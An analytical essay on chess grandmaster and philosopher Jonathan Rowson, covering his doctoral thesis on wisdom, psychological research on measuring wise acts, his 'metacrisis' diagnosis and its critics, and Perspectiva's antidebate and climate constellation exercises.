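# Jonathan Rowson on wisdom and the gap between technological power and human judgment

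## Who Rowson is and what his doctoral work says about wisdom

Jonathan Rowson is a Scottish chess grandmaster and philosopher who writes about wisdom, spirituality and the condition of modern civilisation. He grew up in Aberdeen, won the British chess championship in 2004, 2005 and 2006, and reached 139th in the world. *What chess can teach us about life*, Prospect's review of his memoir, describes him as a strong grandmaster but not one of the two dozen or so players who make a healthy living from the game. He studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, took a master's degree in mind, brain and education at Harvard, and then wrote a doctorate on the concept of wisdom.

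He then went into policy research at the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) in London, where he directed its Social Brain Centre and worked on behaviour change, climate change and the place of spirituality in public life. In 2016 he and the Swedish entrepreneur Tomas Björkman founded Perspectiva, a charity that publishes books, runs a festival and experiments with forms of public conversation. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2024), he described Perspectiva's subject as the relationship between "systems, souls, and society". By this he means the outer world of economy, ecology and technology, the inner life of human beings, and the language and images that express both in public.

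Rowson argues that humanity's wisdom, shared understanding and collective judgment have fallen behind its technological power. "Wisdom gap" is a convenient label for this claim, but it is not his phrase. The claim's significance depends on what he means by wisdom, a question he worked on for years before Perspectiva existed.

### The thesis

Rowson titled his doctoral thesis *From Wisdom Related Knowledge to Wise Acts*, and in the subtitle he proposed to refashion the conception of wisdom to improve people's chances of becoming wiser. He wrote it at the University of Bristol under Guy Claxton, a lay Buddhist academic, according to *We're Not Quite What We Think We Are*, a friendly profile on Emerge, a platform Rowson supports.

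The date of Rowson's doctorate is less certain than the university that awarded it. In *Tasting the Pickle*, an essay on the world's overlapping crises, Rowson (2021) counts eight interrupted years in academic life, then seven in policy research, then five building Perspectiva. That would put the end of the doctorate around 2009. He had the degree by the time the RSA published his report *Transforming Behaviour Change*, because its author note lists it.

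The published guide to the thesis is Jonathan Reams's brief overview in *Studies of Wisdom*, a 2015 special issue of the journal Integral Review. The same issue includes an interview in which Reams and Rowson discuss wisdom, spirituality and, in the title's words, the "virtuality of self". Jim Rutt later read Rowson two lines from the overview on his podcast, The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 127*). The first was Reams's statement that Rowson sees wisdom as a pre-modern idea that has to rely on modern tools to fit a postmodern world, and Rowson did not comment on it. The second was the line Rutt took to be nearest to a conclusion, "The notion of transformative learning as the essence of wisdom", and Rowson replied that he still believed it.

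Rowson's comments to Rutt about universities help explain his remark about modern tools. He had begun studying the subject out of curiosity, after noticing that people heard a lot about intelligence and creativity but little about wisdom. He came to think that the concept fit poorly in most departments because it concerns the good life, and studying it requires value judgments that no experiment can settle. Psychologists therefore struggled with it, and philosophers mostly avoided it. Looking back, he called his project a "meta-theory" of wisdom, an inquiry into why academics had such trouble with an everyday word. He acknowledged that things had changed somewhat since.

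The title and these remarks suggest an argument. Psychologists had found a way to score wisdom-related knowledge, meaning what a person knows about how to live and handle hard life problems. But having such knowledge is different from acting well in a real and difficult situation. A conception of wisdom that stops at knowledge therefore gives poor guidance to anyone who wants to become wiser, because a person could acquire more of it and behave exactly as before. Rowson's remedy is to put transformative learning at the centre, meaning learning that changes how someone sees and responds rather than adding to a stock of information. He has publicly endorsed this last step, but the links between the earlier ones are inferred from the title.

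Rowson opened the thesis with a passage, reproduced by Emerge, from Claxton's book *Noises from the Dark Room*. In it, Claxton writes that the world is in a mess because the human mind is in a mess, and that people's problems are at root psychological and spiritual. An opening quotation from another writer is weak evidence for what a thesis goes on to argue, but it suggests that Rowson's work on wisdom began close to his later diagnosis, the failure of understanding and purpose that he calls the metacrisis.

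### The Berlin wisdom paradigm

The term "wisdom-related knowledge" comes from the psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, who in the 1980s developed a way for raters to score wisdom. They based their model on research into expertise, the knowledge that people build up through long practice in one domain. That research often studied chess. In a well-known experiment, grandmasters who briefly saw a position from a real game remembered it far better than other people did, but lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Rowson has been a subject in studies of this kind, one of the "lab rats", as he put it on The Jim Rutt Show.

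Baltes carried the idea over from chess to life. In the account given in Knowable Magazine's *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?*, he asked people of all ages to think aloud about invented dilemmas. One concerned a close friend who has decided to end their life. Another concerned a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married immediately. Raters then scored each answer from 0 to 7 on five criteria, given here with an illustration of what each might involve in the girl's case:

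- knowledge about life and human nature (what marriage demands, how people of fifteen make decisions);
- strategies for dealing with the situation (what to ask her, whom to involve, how to gain time);
- understanding that people hold different values (families and cultures disagree about early marriage);
- awareness that priorities shift with context (a girl who has lost her parents may want something different from marriage than her classmates would);
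- tolerance of uncertainty (an adviser cannot know how either choice will turn out).

A flat "no, she is too young" would score poorly on most of these, even if it were good advice. High scorers grasped the larger issues, saw more than one possible response, and asked questions that would help the people in the story think through the consequences, while low scorers tended to tell them what to do.

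Using this method, Baltes showed that analytical ability alone does not make a person wise. In a 1990 study, he also found that young, middle-aged and older adults were equally likely to give wise responses. These results bear directly on Rowson's subtitle because, if neither analytical ability nor age is enough to make people wise, it is an open practical question how to improve anyone's chances of becoming wiser.

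Baltes saw wisdom as more than skill at verbal puzzles. The title of the book he was preparing near the end of his life, *Wisdom as Orchestration of Mind and Virtue* (Baltes, 2004), pairs intellect with character, and he planned a section on wisdom in everyday life as more than a narrow professional expertise. But his procedure was limited because raters could score only what people said about someone else's problem, when they had nothing at stake themselves.

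### Knowing what is wise and doing it

Judith Glück, a developmental psychologist at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, did her postdoctoral work with Baltes and sees the same limitation in his method. She told Knowable Magazine that people may respond more wisely to an invented dilemma than they act in their own lives.

Such a gap is awkward for any theory that equates wisdom with knowledge, because someone who gives a wise answer and then acts foolishly does not lack the knowledge. She and her colleague Nic Weststrate developed the integrative model of wisdom to identify what else is needed. Its cognitive components are knowledge about life, the capacity to reflect on oneself, and awareness of the limits of what one knows. The non-cognitive components are an exploratory attitude, concern for other people, and the regulation of emotion, and they affect whether people use what they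 know. They hardly matter in a calm interview, but in a quarrel with a teenager at the end of a long day, a person who cannot control their anger, or who has for the moment stopped caring what the other side thinks, will not draw on the knowledge at all.

Experiments by Igor Grossmann, a computational social scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, fit this picture well. According to Knowable Magazine, Grossmann asks people to write about their own difficulties in the third person, or to consider political events as though they lived in a distant country. They then score modestly higher on his scale of wise reasoning, which covers intellectual humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, attention to several viewpoints and the search for compromise. Switching from "I" to "she" teaches people nothing about life, so the better reasoning must draw on something they already had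 and were not using. This is probably the best support in the psychological literature for the distinction in Rowson's title, although Grossmann too scores what people write.

There is a parallel in chess, though Rowson did not draw it himself. He told Rutt how Magnus Carlsen, for years the strongest player in the world, beats other top grandmasters. Carlsen sets them one problem after another until, after ten or twenty correct replies, they blunder. Rowson attributed the blunder to eroded willpower, not to any failure to understand the position, which means that teaching them more about chess would not have prevented it.

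Glück's model still includes knowledge as a component of wisdom, and a warm, self-controlled person who understands little about adolescents may give the 15-year-old terrible advice. The evidence therefore supports the view that knowledge is necessary but far from sufficient for wisdom, which is a weaker thesis than a quick reading of "from knowledge to acts" might suggest.

Transformative learning, Rowson's candidate for the essence of wisdom, has had less support. His view resembles theories of adult development, which hold that people pass through stages of increasingly complex understanding, and he has admitted that he was once enthusiastic about such theories. If that kind of growth were the essence of wisdom, people at later stages should be wiser. Sharon Spano tested something close to this in the same special issue of Integral Review (2015). She interviewed twelve executives she had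 assessed as at conventional or later stages of development, and found no significant difference in how they described their own propensity for wisdom. Self-descriptions from twelve people are weak evidence against the idea, and stage theory is only one way to define "transformative". But a defender of Rowson's view would still need to say which transformations count, and how to recognise one without first deciding that the person had become wiser.

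### Why wise acts are hard to measure

Researchers who want to get closer to how people actually behave have tried several methods, each with a drawback. Glück asks people to describe a difficult event from their own lives, what they learned from it and what they would do differently. Using this method, she and Weststrate reported in 2017 that people who looked back on an event to understand themselves had higher wisdom scores, while those who concluded that it had all been for the best were happier but not necessarily wiser. The drawback, she told Knowable Magazine, is that one person describes a broken relationship and another a dispute with a neighbour over an overhanging branch, and raters can't score the two on the same scale.

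Questionnaires let researchers compare people's wisdom, but they create a worse problem by relying on people to rate themselves. Wise people tend to be humble and may mark themselves down, while fools may rate themselves too highly. Monika Ardelt, a sociologist at the University of Florida, thinks Baltes and Grossmann wrongly left emotional skills out of their definitions. Her own widely used scale includes compassion and asks people whether statements such as "I can be comfortable with all kinds of people" apply to them. She used it in one of the few attempts to show that teaching can make people wiser, a 2020 study that compared 165 students on courses that had them practise wisdom-enhancing methods with 153 on ordinary academic courses. Over a semester, the first group's scores rose by 2.5 percent, while the second group's fell. But the students were rating themselves straight after a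 course that encouraged them to be wise, so the small rise doesn't show whether any of them handled a hard situation better.

Researchers can also ask people who they think is wise. Drew Krafcik, also writing in Integral Review, found twenty exemplars by peer nomination, then tested and interviewed them. Peers have at least seen the person act over years and under pressure. But they nominate people who fit their own idea of wisdom, so a researcher who finds that the exemplars are humble and spiritual may have learned mainly what the nominators admire.

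Wisdom is also hard to judge from a single act. Howard Nusbaum, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, points out that stress, fatigue and frustration easily disrupt thinking, so few people will be wise all the time. The result of an act is also weak evidence of good judgment, since a careful decision can end badly and a reckless one can succeed. Chess ratings avoid both problems, but nothing comparable exists for raising children or governing a country. Chess players play hundreds of games under fixed rules, each game has a clear result, and a player's Elo rating changes according to whether the result beat expectation. Rowson's peak rating of 2599 came from his games, and no interview about imaginary positions could have produced it.

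Rowson's refashioning of wisdom therefore makes his larger argument harder to support. Showing that wisdom lags behind technological power would require comparing the two over time. The Berlin scores might have served as a rough start, although they go back only to the 1980s and describe individuals, whereas the wisdom gap concerns what humanity does collectively. If wisdom lies in acts, the scores are of doubtful use even as a rough start.

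Rowson often quotes an essay in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes climate change as a problem beyond humanity's present cognitive and emotional abilities. He told Rutt that the question is what those abilities are and how to increase them substantially. This framing compares ability with the size of a task, so it doesn't require anyone to show that people used to be wiser. But it does require evidence of ability that is independent of the outcome. Without that evidence, every collective failure will look like a shortage of wisdom, including failures caused by conflicting interests or bad luck.

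## Why he thinks collective judgment falls behind technological power

Rowson's doctorate dealt with the gap between knowing and acting in individuals, and his later essays deal with a very similar gap in whole societies. His main example is climate change. Governments have known for decades that burning fossil fuels heats the planet, but emissions have kept rising.

### Emergency, crisis and metacrisis

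In *How to Think About the Meta-Crisis without Getting Too Excited*, Rowson (2020) separates three aspects of climate change that campaigners often run together. The emergency is the shortage of time, which calls for action. The crisis is that existing forms of government, economic arrangements, technology and social norms leave too little room for adequate action, so people must also change them. The metacrisis is whatever stops people from making those changes even when they see the need. Rowson calls it "the tenacity of our inertia" and describes it as educational, spiritual and epistemic (concerning how people come to know things).

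He illustrates the difference with green growth, the policy of cutting emissions while the economy keeps expanding. He cites a 2019 paper in *Science* by Tim Jackson and Peter Victor as a strong case that green growth is very unlikely to be enough. In his longer essay *Tasting the Pickle*, Rowson imagines most people in power reading the paper, agreeing with all of it and giving up growth as a goal for rich countries, which he thinks is not at all likely. He writes that some apparent truths are politically unacceptable, partly because people are unwilling to accept them and partly because they do not know how.

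If he is right, another report on the dangers of warming will achieve little, because a lack of information is no longer the main obstacle. But the example depends heavily on Jackson and Victor. A reader who thinks cheap solar power and carbon taxes are enough will see a difficult policy problem rather than a metacrisis.

### The ten flavours

Rowson published *Tasting the Pickle* in February 2021, having written it during the Covid lockdowns. The pickle is the world's predicament. He warns that trying to capture the metacrisis in a single definition is a trap, and describes ten "flavours" of it instead:

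1. Politics: there is no "We" able to act for humanity.
2. World systems: people fail to see how separate crises connect.
3. History: culture is not changing quickly enough, and neither modern faith in progress nor postmodern criticism of it has produced a successor.
4. Education: societies are failing to learn how to learn.
5. Ideology: political systems undermine themselves by following their own logic.
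6. Knowledge: people's rival pictures of the world are part of the world they have to understand.
7. Design: competition and powerful technology together reward self-destructive behaviour.
8. Consciousness: people's thoughts, values and actions do not fit together, and they cannot say why.
9. Imagination: shared assumptions limit the futures that people can picture.
10. Worldview: people use spirituality to avoid psychological and political problems, or they disregard it altogether.

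Rowson comes closest to stating the wisdom gap outright in his discussion of history. Everyone knows "from abundant misquotations of Einstein", he writes, that cultural and moral progress has to keep pace with technology and the economy, and it is not doing so. He doesn't measure the gap, but he suggests two reasons it might grow. First, some technologies make further technologies possible, so technical power compounds, and he describes no comparable process for judgment. Second, technology can damage judgment directly. Rowson worries that social media users share so much of the same imagery that their imaginations are becoming more alike.

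The missing "We" is the flavour that bears most directly on collective judgment. Keeping global warming to 1.5°C would mean leaving virtually all coal in the ground. The case for doing so is compelling for the inhabitants of Tuvalu, a low-lying island state in the Pacific, but an official responsible for millions of families without adequate energy in a coal-rich part of India may see it differently. Each could be judging well given their circumstances. So when a campaigner says that "we" must stop burning coal, the word refers to a group that cannot yet make decisions as a group. Rowson credits the writer Bonnitta Roy with the practical point that people need to find the scale at which a "we" can do things.

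His answer is collective individuation. Individuation is Carl Jung's term for becoming a distinct person with a voice of one's own, and Rowson adds that people should do this in response to their historical and ecological situation. He thinks large-scale cooperation may depend on individuals who can judge for themselves, since a mass of suggestible people is easy to manipulate. This idea is the closest link between his work on personal wisdom and his diagnosis of society. It is incomplete, though, because the official and the islander could both be fully individuated and still want different things, and somebody would have to decide how much coal to burn.

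Rowson complains that schools and governments pursue goals such as getting a job or raising national income, and use methods such as teaching to the test, and that together these amount to a destructive way of life. He lists what people would need to learn as five questions. What is going on, and how do we know? Are we capable of doing what we need to do? Who has the right to say what we should do? What ultimately matters? What would a viable future look and feel like? Only the first two resemble anything in an ordinary syllabus, and expertise cannot answer the third, because it is about authority.

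The ideological flavour of the meta-crisis comes from the theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst, whose book *The Politics of Virtue* introduced Rowson to the term. In their sense, a system is in meta-crisis when its own success weakens what it depends on. Rowson's fullest example is the political scientist Patrick Deneen's argument about liberalism. Deneen argues that when liberal states protected individuals through law, they weakened the institutions that stood between the individual and the state. This left citizens both more isolated and more dependent on government. Liberals also freed markets, which gave commercial firms new power to coerce.

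Rowson thinks people miss such patterns because they argue within a framework and seldom examine it. He writes that during the dispute over Brexit, politicians called one proposal after another democratic or undemocratic, and almost nobody asked what democracy might mean. He overstates this, because much of the dispute was about whether a referendum or Parliament should have the last word, which is a question about what democracy requires. The British examined the framework at great length and remained divided.

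The essay also states Perspectiva's purpose, which is to help bring about a world that is, "at the very least, technologically wise and ecologically sound". Rowson does not define technological wisdom there. He comes closest in one item on a list of features of a better society, where people would not be "beholden to addictive gadgets and platforms", would control their own behaviour, and would be properly paid for the use of their data. This describes a wise user of technology but gives little idea of how a wise society would decide which technologies to build.

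### Why he prefers "metacrisis" to "polycrisis"

The French thinker Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s, and the historian Adam Tooze recently popularised it. It refers to several failing systems that make one another worse. On The Great Simplification, Rowson gave the pandemic as a classic case. Governments closed schools and businesses for health reasons, and the effects spread through education and the economy until it was no longer clear where to intervene.

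Rowson accepts "polycrisis" as a description but argues that it leaves out interiority, the inner side of human life. An analyst of the polycrisis studies the world as an "it", a set of systems in need of repair, and can keep talking like a technocrat without asking what people feel, what they value or what they think life is for. Rowson uses the prefix "meta" because it can mean within and beyond as well as after, and he wants people to look in those directions too. One could infer from his argument that a study of the pandemic should cover what fear and isolation did to people's judgment, and what they were trying to preserve, as well as the links between hospitals and schools.

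Rowson (2023) set out the case at length in *Prefixing the World*, by which time he had changed his position on the term "metacrisis" in two ways. In 2020 he had called it "a little too clever for its own good" and said it worked better as a tool of analysis than as a call to action, but he now wrote that it "really is" a call to action. He also offered a definition, which he said might change, although he had warned against a single definition in 2021. He defined the metacrisis as a threat to truth, beauty and goodness that arises because people persistently misunderstand and misvalue reality. He called this "a multi-faceted delusion" and treated it as a root cause of the world's other crises.

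That is a much stronger claim than the one he made in 2020. Someone can agree that inertia has an inner side that systems experts neglect without believing that one great misreading of reality lies behind war, inequality and climate change.

His 2023 definition also traced the delusion to the exhaustion of modernity, the era of faith in science, reason and progress. He has since become less sure that the era is over. Rowson (2025), in *Flirting with Modernity(1)*, wrote that reports of modernity's death "can feel exaggerated" and that he wanted to defend the world people have made, given how much worse life has been. A week later, in *Flirting with Modernity(2)*, he wrote that he lacked conviction when he stated the first of Perspectiva's ten premises, that humanity is living in "a time between worlds". He did not dispute any particular detail in the work of Zak Stein, the philosopher of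 education who coined the phrase, but speaking in such terms made him feel incredulous and perhaps vainglorious.

These doubts weaken only the historical part of his diagnosis. He had already said on The Great Simplification in 2024 that he was not ready to declare modernity finished. In the same conversation, he said he was "100 percent sure" that any viable and desirable future depends on a fundamental shift in people's relationship to reality.

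### Earlier versions of the claim

Before Rowson, the British philosopher Nicholas Maxwell argued in *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (1984), whose title resembles that of Rowson's thesis, that knowledge and power have outrun wisdom. He criticised universities for assuming that academics should first acquire knowledge and then apply it to human problems. In his view, solving a problem rationally requires people to state it, propose solutions and criticise them, and people solve problems of living through what they do. Scholars who put knowledge first give that work little attention. As a result, he thought, science greatly increases what people can do, for good or harm, while universities do little to help them choose well. Maxwell defined wisdom as the capacity to realise what is of value in life, for oneself and others.

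Rowson made a similar point to Jim Rutt, that wisdom fits badly into university departments. Maxwell's version is easier to test because he blamed universities specifically and proposed that they reorganise their work around problems of living. If they did so and public decisions got no better, that would count against his view.

The biologist E. O. Wilson gave the best-known statement of the gap at a public event at Harvard in 2009, when he said that humanity has "Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology". His remark offers a rough explanation of the lag, since emotions evolve over many thousands of years, institutions change over decades or centuries, and technology changes within a few years. On this view, closing the gap depends mostly on reforming institutions, because human nature changes too slowly. Rowson is more hopeful because he thinks education, culture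 and practice can alter how people perceive and what they care about. Much of his project depends on this being possible within a few generations.

Other writers with related ideas use similar language. In *Tasting the Pickle*, Rowson quotes Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American writer on catastrophic risk, who says that people with the destructive power of gods need the wisdom of bodhisattvas, Buddhist figures devoted to freeing others from suffering. In *In Tech We Trust*, Pollock, Barbier and Bell (2026) use the phrase "The Wisdom Gap" for the claim that humanity's powers keep outgrowing its capacity to use them wisely.

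### Are incentives the real problem?

Competition can lead to bad outcomes even when everyone involved judges well. Suppose that ten governments are each deciding whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 4 units and brings a benefit of 1 unit to each of the ten. If everyone cuts, each country gains 10, pays 4 and ends up 6 ahead. But whatever the others do, a government that refuses saves 4 and loses only 1. So all ten refuse and gain nothing, although each understood the situation completely. The numbers are invented, but many real disputes over shared resources have the same structure. Writers on the metacrisis often call it Moloch, after the god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed their children.

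On this account, the problem lies in the incentives. In the 2026 blog post *What Is the Meta-Crisis?*, NonZeroSumJames even defines the metacrisis as "a massive coordination problem". The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gives the objection some support. Under it, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without first having to transform human consciousness. They had substitutes within reach, and they restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty.

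Rowson includes the trap as the seventh of his flavours. He takes from Schmachtenberger the idea that win-lose competition, multiplied by increasingly powerful technology, ends in self-destruction. In *What is Worldmaking?*, Rowson (2026) reported a speaker's version of this formula with AI in place of technology, and treated it as a clear enough premise.

His best reply draws on Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources. Collective action solutions, he writes, are "every bit as real as collective action problems". Ostrom studied fisheries, irrigation systems and mountain pastures whose users avoided ruin for generations by making rules, watching one another and punishing cheats. Rowson told Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification, that in practice, trust, trade-offs and rituals often resolve problems that look insurmountable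 in the abstract. People partly create their own incentives, and they need judgment to create better ones.

In the invented example, cutting emissions would be worthwhile for a government even if it acted alone, provided it gave a benefit to foreigners more than a third of the weight it gave a benefit at home. People can therefore break the trap by changing what they care about, but not just by understanding it better. But a government that acted on such concern while its rivals did not would bear the cost, and its voters might replace it. Ostrom's communities dealt with this problem through monitoring and penalties, but the cases in her main book involved at most about 15,000 people, who depended heavily on the resource they shared. Rowson needs something similar to work among states. Wiser citizens might make such agreements easier to reach, but the incentives objection stands unless states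 can enforce them.

### Is the diagnosis too broad?

Rowson describes the metacrisis so broadly that little could count as evidence against it. He gives it ten flavours, four spellings and a root cause in humanity's relationship to reality. He also calls the mixture of progress and collapse "a feature of the crisis, not a bug", so falling poverty fits the diagnosis as well as rising emissions do. He acknowledges some of this in *Tasting the Pickle*, where he discusses the "hard fork" hypothesis that civilisation must soon either reach a higher order or collapse. He says he can't tell whether the hypothesis is an axiom, a useful rule of thumb or an article of faith, and that there are no data to show whether such a turning point is near.

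The most direct criticism comes from *Mind over matter?*, a conversation between two researchers at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian centre that studies the polycrisis. Thomas Homer-Dixon, the institute's director, finds Rowson's argument important but reads him as saying that the problem is "ideas all the way down", so that repairing consciousness would repair everything else. He thinks this neglects material causes, above all modern societies' dependence on the dense energy in fossil fuels. Megan Shipman objects to Rowson's language, asking what it could mean to say, as he does, that the denial of death lies at the root of inertia over climate change. She also defends describing the crises, because people have to understand how they interact before they can act on them, and she thinks Rowson overstates the power people have within themselves.

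Rowson and Homer-Dixon's team are closer than their dispute suggests. *Prefixing the World* includes a five-question quiz. Rowson answered yes to every question and expected supporters of "polycrisis" to answer no. Homer-Dixon called the quiz a straw man. His team would agree with Rowson that the usual methods of powerful people tend to make problems worse, that the present moment calls for a fundamental shift in people's relationship to reality, and that terminology matters. They would say "perhaps" when asked whether the idea of crisis is itself an obstacle. They reject only the idea that the world's problems have an underlying cause, because they consider any search for a single cause reductionist.

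Rowson had partly answered them in advance. He wrote in *Prefixing the World* that he was not claiming that political problems have spiritual roots and therefore spiritual solutions. He argued that such problems arise in a culture with spiritual dimensions, and that reformers who ignore those dimensions will keep failing. Shipman could agree with most of this, since she accepts that worldviews have to change. But Rowson's position is hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same essay, that the world's problems have an underlying cause that is something like a delusion.

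Rowson has a better answer to the complaint that nobody can act on so broad a diagnosis. On The Great Simplification, he said that people should treat the global picture as the context for their actions, not as the place where they act. There is no world government to receive a global plan, so the task is to act locally, in a town, a profession or an online community, and to coordinate what people do there. In *The problem with 'polycrisis'*, Andrew Curry (2023) reported that Rowson had persuaded him that "metacrisis" leaves people more scope to act than "polycrisis" does.

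That claim is about how a word affects the people who use it. Researchers could test it by giving people one account or the other and observing what they do next, but the result would not show that the diagnosis is true. To show that, Rowson would have to pick one part of the diagnosis, such as the claim that unexamined assumptions stop officials from acting on what they know, and find cases where the incentives were the same but the assumptions differed.

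## How he proposes to improve collective judgment

Rowson's remedies are smaller in scale than the problem he diagnoses. When Nate Hagens asked him how to get beyond criticising the present system, his quick answer was "experimentation". Pressed for advice listeners could use, he said to "move towards the body and relationships". He has championed expert generalists and tried out two kinds of group exercise, the antidebate and the climate constellation.

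### The expert generalist

Perspectiva calls itself a community of expert generalists. On The Great Simplification, Rowson explained the idea with what he admitted was a caricature of how people come to specialise. A child who is top of the class enjoys the feeling, so at secondary school and university she picks subjects in which she can stay on top. She may become the best in the world at one thing but lose sight of almost everything else.

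He thinks specialists serve a stable society well, because it needs precise and detailed answers. In unstable times, people also have to work out what they need to know and how one field bears on another. During a pandemic, for example, an epidemiologist can estimate how far closing schools would slow the virus, but someone still has to weigh that benefit against the harm to children and the economy.

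Rowson says an expert generalist must know at least one field from the inside, after something like the proverbial 10,000 hours of practice, because a generalist who has never mastered anything is easy to fool. His examples range from energy economics and chess to guitar playing, parenting and looking after dogs. Such a person, he says, can sense competence in other fields and can tell whom to trust, what to ask and which knowledge is missing. They then call in specialists. Someone with a sociological theory about time, for instance, might need a theoretical physicist to check it.

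This condition is the weakest part of the proposal, because expertise often fails to transfer. Grandmasters' memory for real positions does not carry over even to random ones, and virology is much further from chess. Chess players, whose opponents soon punish bad moves, might even become overconfident about fields where mistakes take decades to show. Rowson claims only that experts learn to recognise expertise, which is plausible, but he offered Hagens no evidence for it. The case for breadth itself is stronger. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored tens of thousands of political forecasts, found that experts who drew on many ideas did somewhat better than those committed to one big idea.

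Hagens said that few people besides librarians and perhaps hedge fund managers are paid to be generalists. Rowson agreed that generalists lack status and said he wanted institutions to respect them more. He partly blamed universities for burdening academics with administration and the search for funding, but said he had no idea how to save the university system.

### Why Perspectiva wanted an alternative to debate

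In *Antidebate*, a statement of the project's aims, the charity Perspectiva argues that public debate now damages the shared understanding it should protect. Debates reward quick, confident speakers who attack the weakest part of the other side's case, and they usually reduce a question to two positions. Perspectiva suggests that the first US presidential debate of 2020 was a low point, and that few viewers would have felt wiser afterwards.

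Perspectiva values dialogue but doubts that it can reach enough people. The charity says patient, empathetic conversation lacks the "visceral hit of a public contest". The antidebate therefore remains a contest, but according to the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the project, victory depends on humility, empathy and truth-seeking, and players try to show that they understand better than others.

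### What happens in an antidebate

TU Delft's *The Antidebate*, the Dutch university's announcement of an afternoon session led by Perspectiva's Michael Bready, sets out three acts:

1. Participants reflect on what really matters, then vote on which subject most deserves the group's attention.
2. They move between small groups and the whole room, exploring their thoughts, feelings and values about the question.
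3. They "swarm", which means that people take a stand for what they believe and try to persuade others to join them.

The format varies. Perspectiva's *The Antidebate* advertised a session on peace, held in December 2022, for which the organisers chose the statement "If Peace is the Way, we will always have Violence" in advance. They asked people to respond beforehand through Pol.is, an online tool that groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments. The organisers wanted to deepen appreciation and respect, and said explicitly that they were not looking for common ground. Rowson has also drawn on the way Quakers speak, according to the episode notes for *EP 229 Jonathan Rowson on the Antidebate* (2024), a conversation with Jim Rutt. Quakers traditionally sit in silence until someone feels moved to speak.

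In the same episode, Rowson and Rutt discussed why a group need not answer its question. Perspectiva looks for two other results, a shared experience of paradox and "verition", which it defines as an embodied experience of "being-in-truth". It also proposes to assess the emotional, aesthetic and spiritual qualities of people's contributions as well as the intellectual ones, using rubrics that describe better and worse performance.

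Verition is a poor test of collective judgment, because people can feel that they are in the truth when they are wrong. Swarming may make this worse, because everyone can see which way the others are going. A likeable speaker with a bad argument could gather a crowd, which would then attract more people.

Rowson gave Hagens the example of a session on climate change. The participants proposed questions, argued for them and voted, settling on the contention that humanity is too weak to solve the climate crisis. Agreement with the claim was not their reason for choosing it. Some hated it and wanted to attack it, while others felt that the group had finally reached the real problem. They then asked what "too weak" meant and who was too weak: you, me or somebody else.

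Rowson contrasted this with what he called a "get the bastards" conversation, in which everyone blames the fossil fuel companies. He accepts that power and responsibility are unequal, and that it matters how much of the world's emissions come from a small number of firms. But he said blaming them feels only partly right to him, since he uses fossil fuels too and doesn't protest in the streets about them every day.

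The participants were right to ask who was too weak, given Rowson's point about the missing "We". But "weak" is a loaded word. Governments that refuse to cut emissions may be responding rationally to their incentives, and a group that spends its afternoon discussing human weakness could easily miss this. Rowson didn't tell Hagens what the group concluded or whether anyone changed their mind.

### The climate constellation

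Rowson ran an earlier experiment at the RSA, raising money for an inquiry that used constellations, a method borrowed from therapy. One person describes a problem in ordinary language and then, without thinking too hard, picks people in the room to stand for the parties involved. A facilitator asks the stand-ins what they feel in their bodies and moves them around until the arrangement settles. Rowson insists this differs from role play, because nobody is supposed to act a part.

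In the session he described, a woman who worked on climate change brought the problem. Her job required her to treat the fossil fuel industry as the enemy almost every day, which felt disingenuous to her because her own life depended on its products. She chose people to represent fossil fuels, other parties and herself. Rowson thought her choice for fossil fuels, a tall white man, was close to typecasting.

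Once the group had settled, the facilitator had this man say "I am evil" and asked how it felt. "Bollocks," he replied. He then tried "I am the past" and said it felt better and about right. Rowson recalled the moment as cathartic for the woman, who no longer had to hate the industry because her task was to help it become the past. He added, as an aside, that the companies might also be evil.

The exercise may have helped her a good deal. People who see an industry as a stage to leave behind can ask practical questions about its workers and pension funds that they might not ask about an enemy. But the exercise produced no evidence about the industry, since the man was a volunteer reporting his own sensations. The facilitator also supplied both sentences, and few people would feel comfortable calling themselves evil. And "I am the past" expresses a hope, since fossil fuels still supply most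 of the world's energy.

Rowson traces his interest in the other side's position partly to chess, which taught him "the legitimacy of the opponent". He sometimes imagines being Shell's chief executive, trying to persuade the board of something, and asks himself what he could and couldn't do. This exercise is useful for anyone who wants to change a company's behaviour, and it takes knowledge of the company as well as sympathy. Rowson didn't say whether anyone from the industry took part in the constellation.

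### Do these practices work?

The evidence is anecdotal. The John Templeton Foundation described a two-year plan in which Perspectiva would test its rubrics, hold public prototypes, produce a book-length guide and then apply for more money to expand. Perspectiva appears not to have published results from the rubrics. Its newsletter posts between December 2025 and May 2026 covered topics such as spirituality, friendship and phone-free gatherings, and none was an evaluation of the antidebate. No evaluation of the constellation seems to exist either.

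Other people have taken up the idea. A London group tried an antidebate on systems change at a gathering of 21 people, according to Integral Altruism's *int/a meetup #7*. Liv Boeree has hosted what she calls an "anti-debate" on AI policy, with a format considerably different from Perspectiva's. Two speakers first debated in the usual way, then made the best case for each other's views, attacked their own arguments and looked for a synthesis. She described the format as still experimental and asked for suggestions.

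Her version would be easier to evaluate, because a researcher could ask each speaker whether the other had stated their view fairly. Researchers could test Perspectiva's antidebate in a similar way, by randomly assigning people to an antidebate or an ordinary discussion and asking them a month later to explain the position they had opposed. People who held that position would judge the explanations. If they rated the antidebaters' explanations no higher, the antidebate would have failed at one of its main purposes.

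### Should reform start with institutions?

Even if the exercises worked, they might be the wrong place to start. Igor Grossmann, who studies wise reasoning in individuals, has come to doubt his own field's habits. In *A wiser society, one person at a time?* (2026), he reports that he and Charles Cassidy, his co-host on the podcast On Wisdom, decided to ask every guest what structural changes would help communities make wiser decisions. The guests were eminent behavioural scientists, but most gave advice for individuals, such as regulating emotions or considering other perspectives. Grossmann calls the assumption that wise people will add up to a wise society "trickle-up wisdom".

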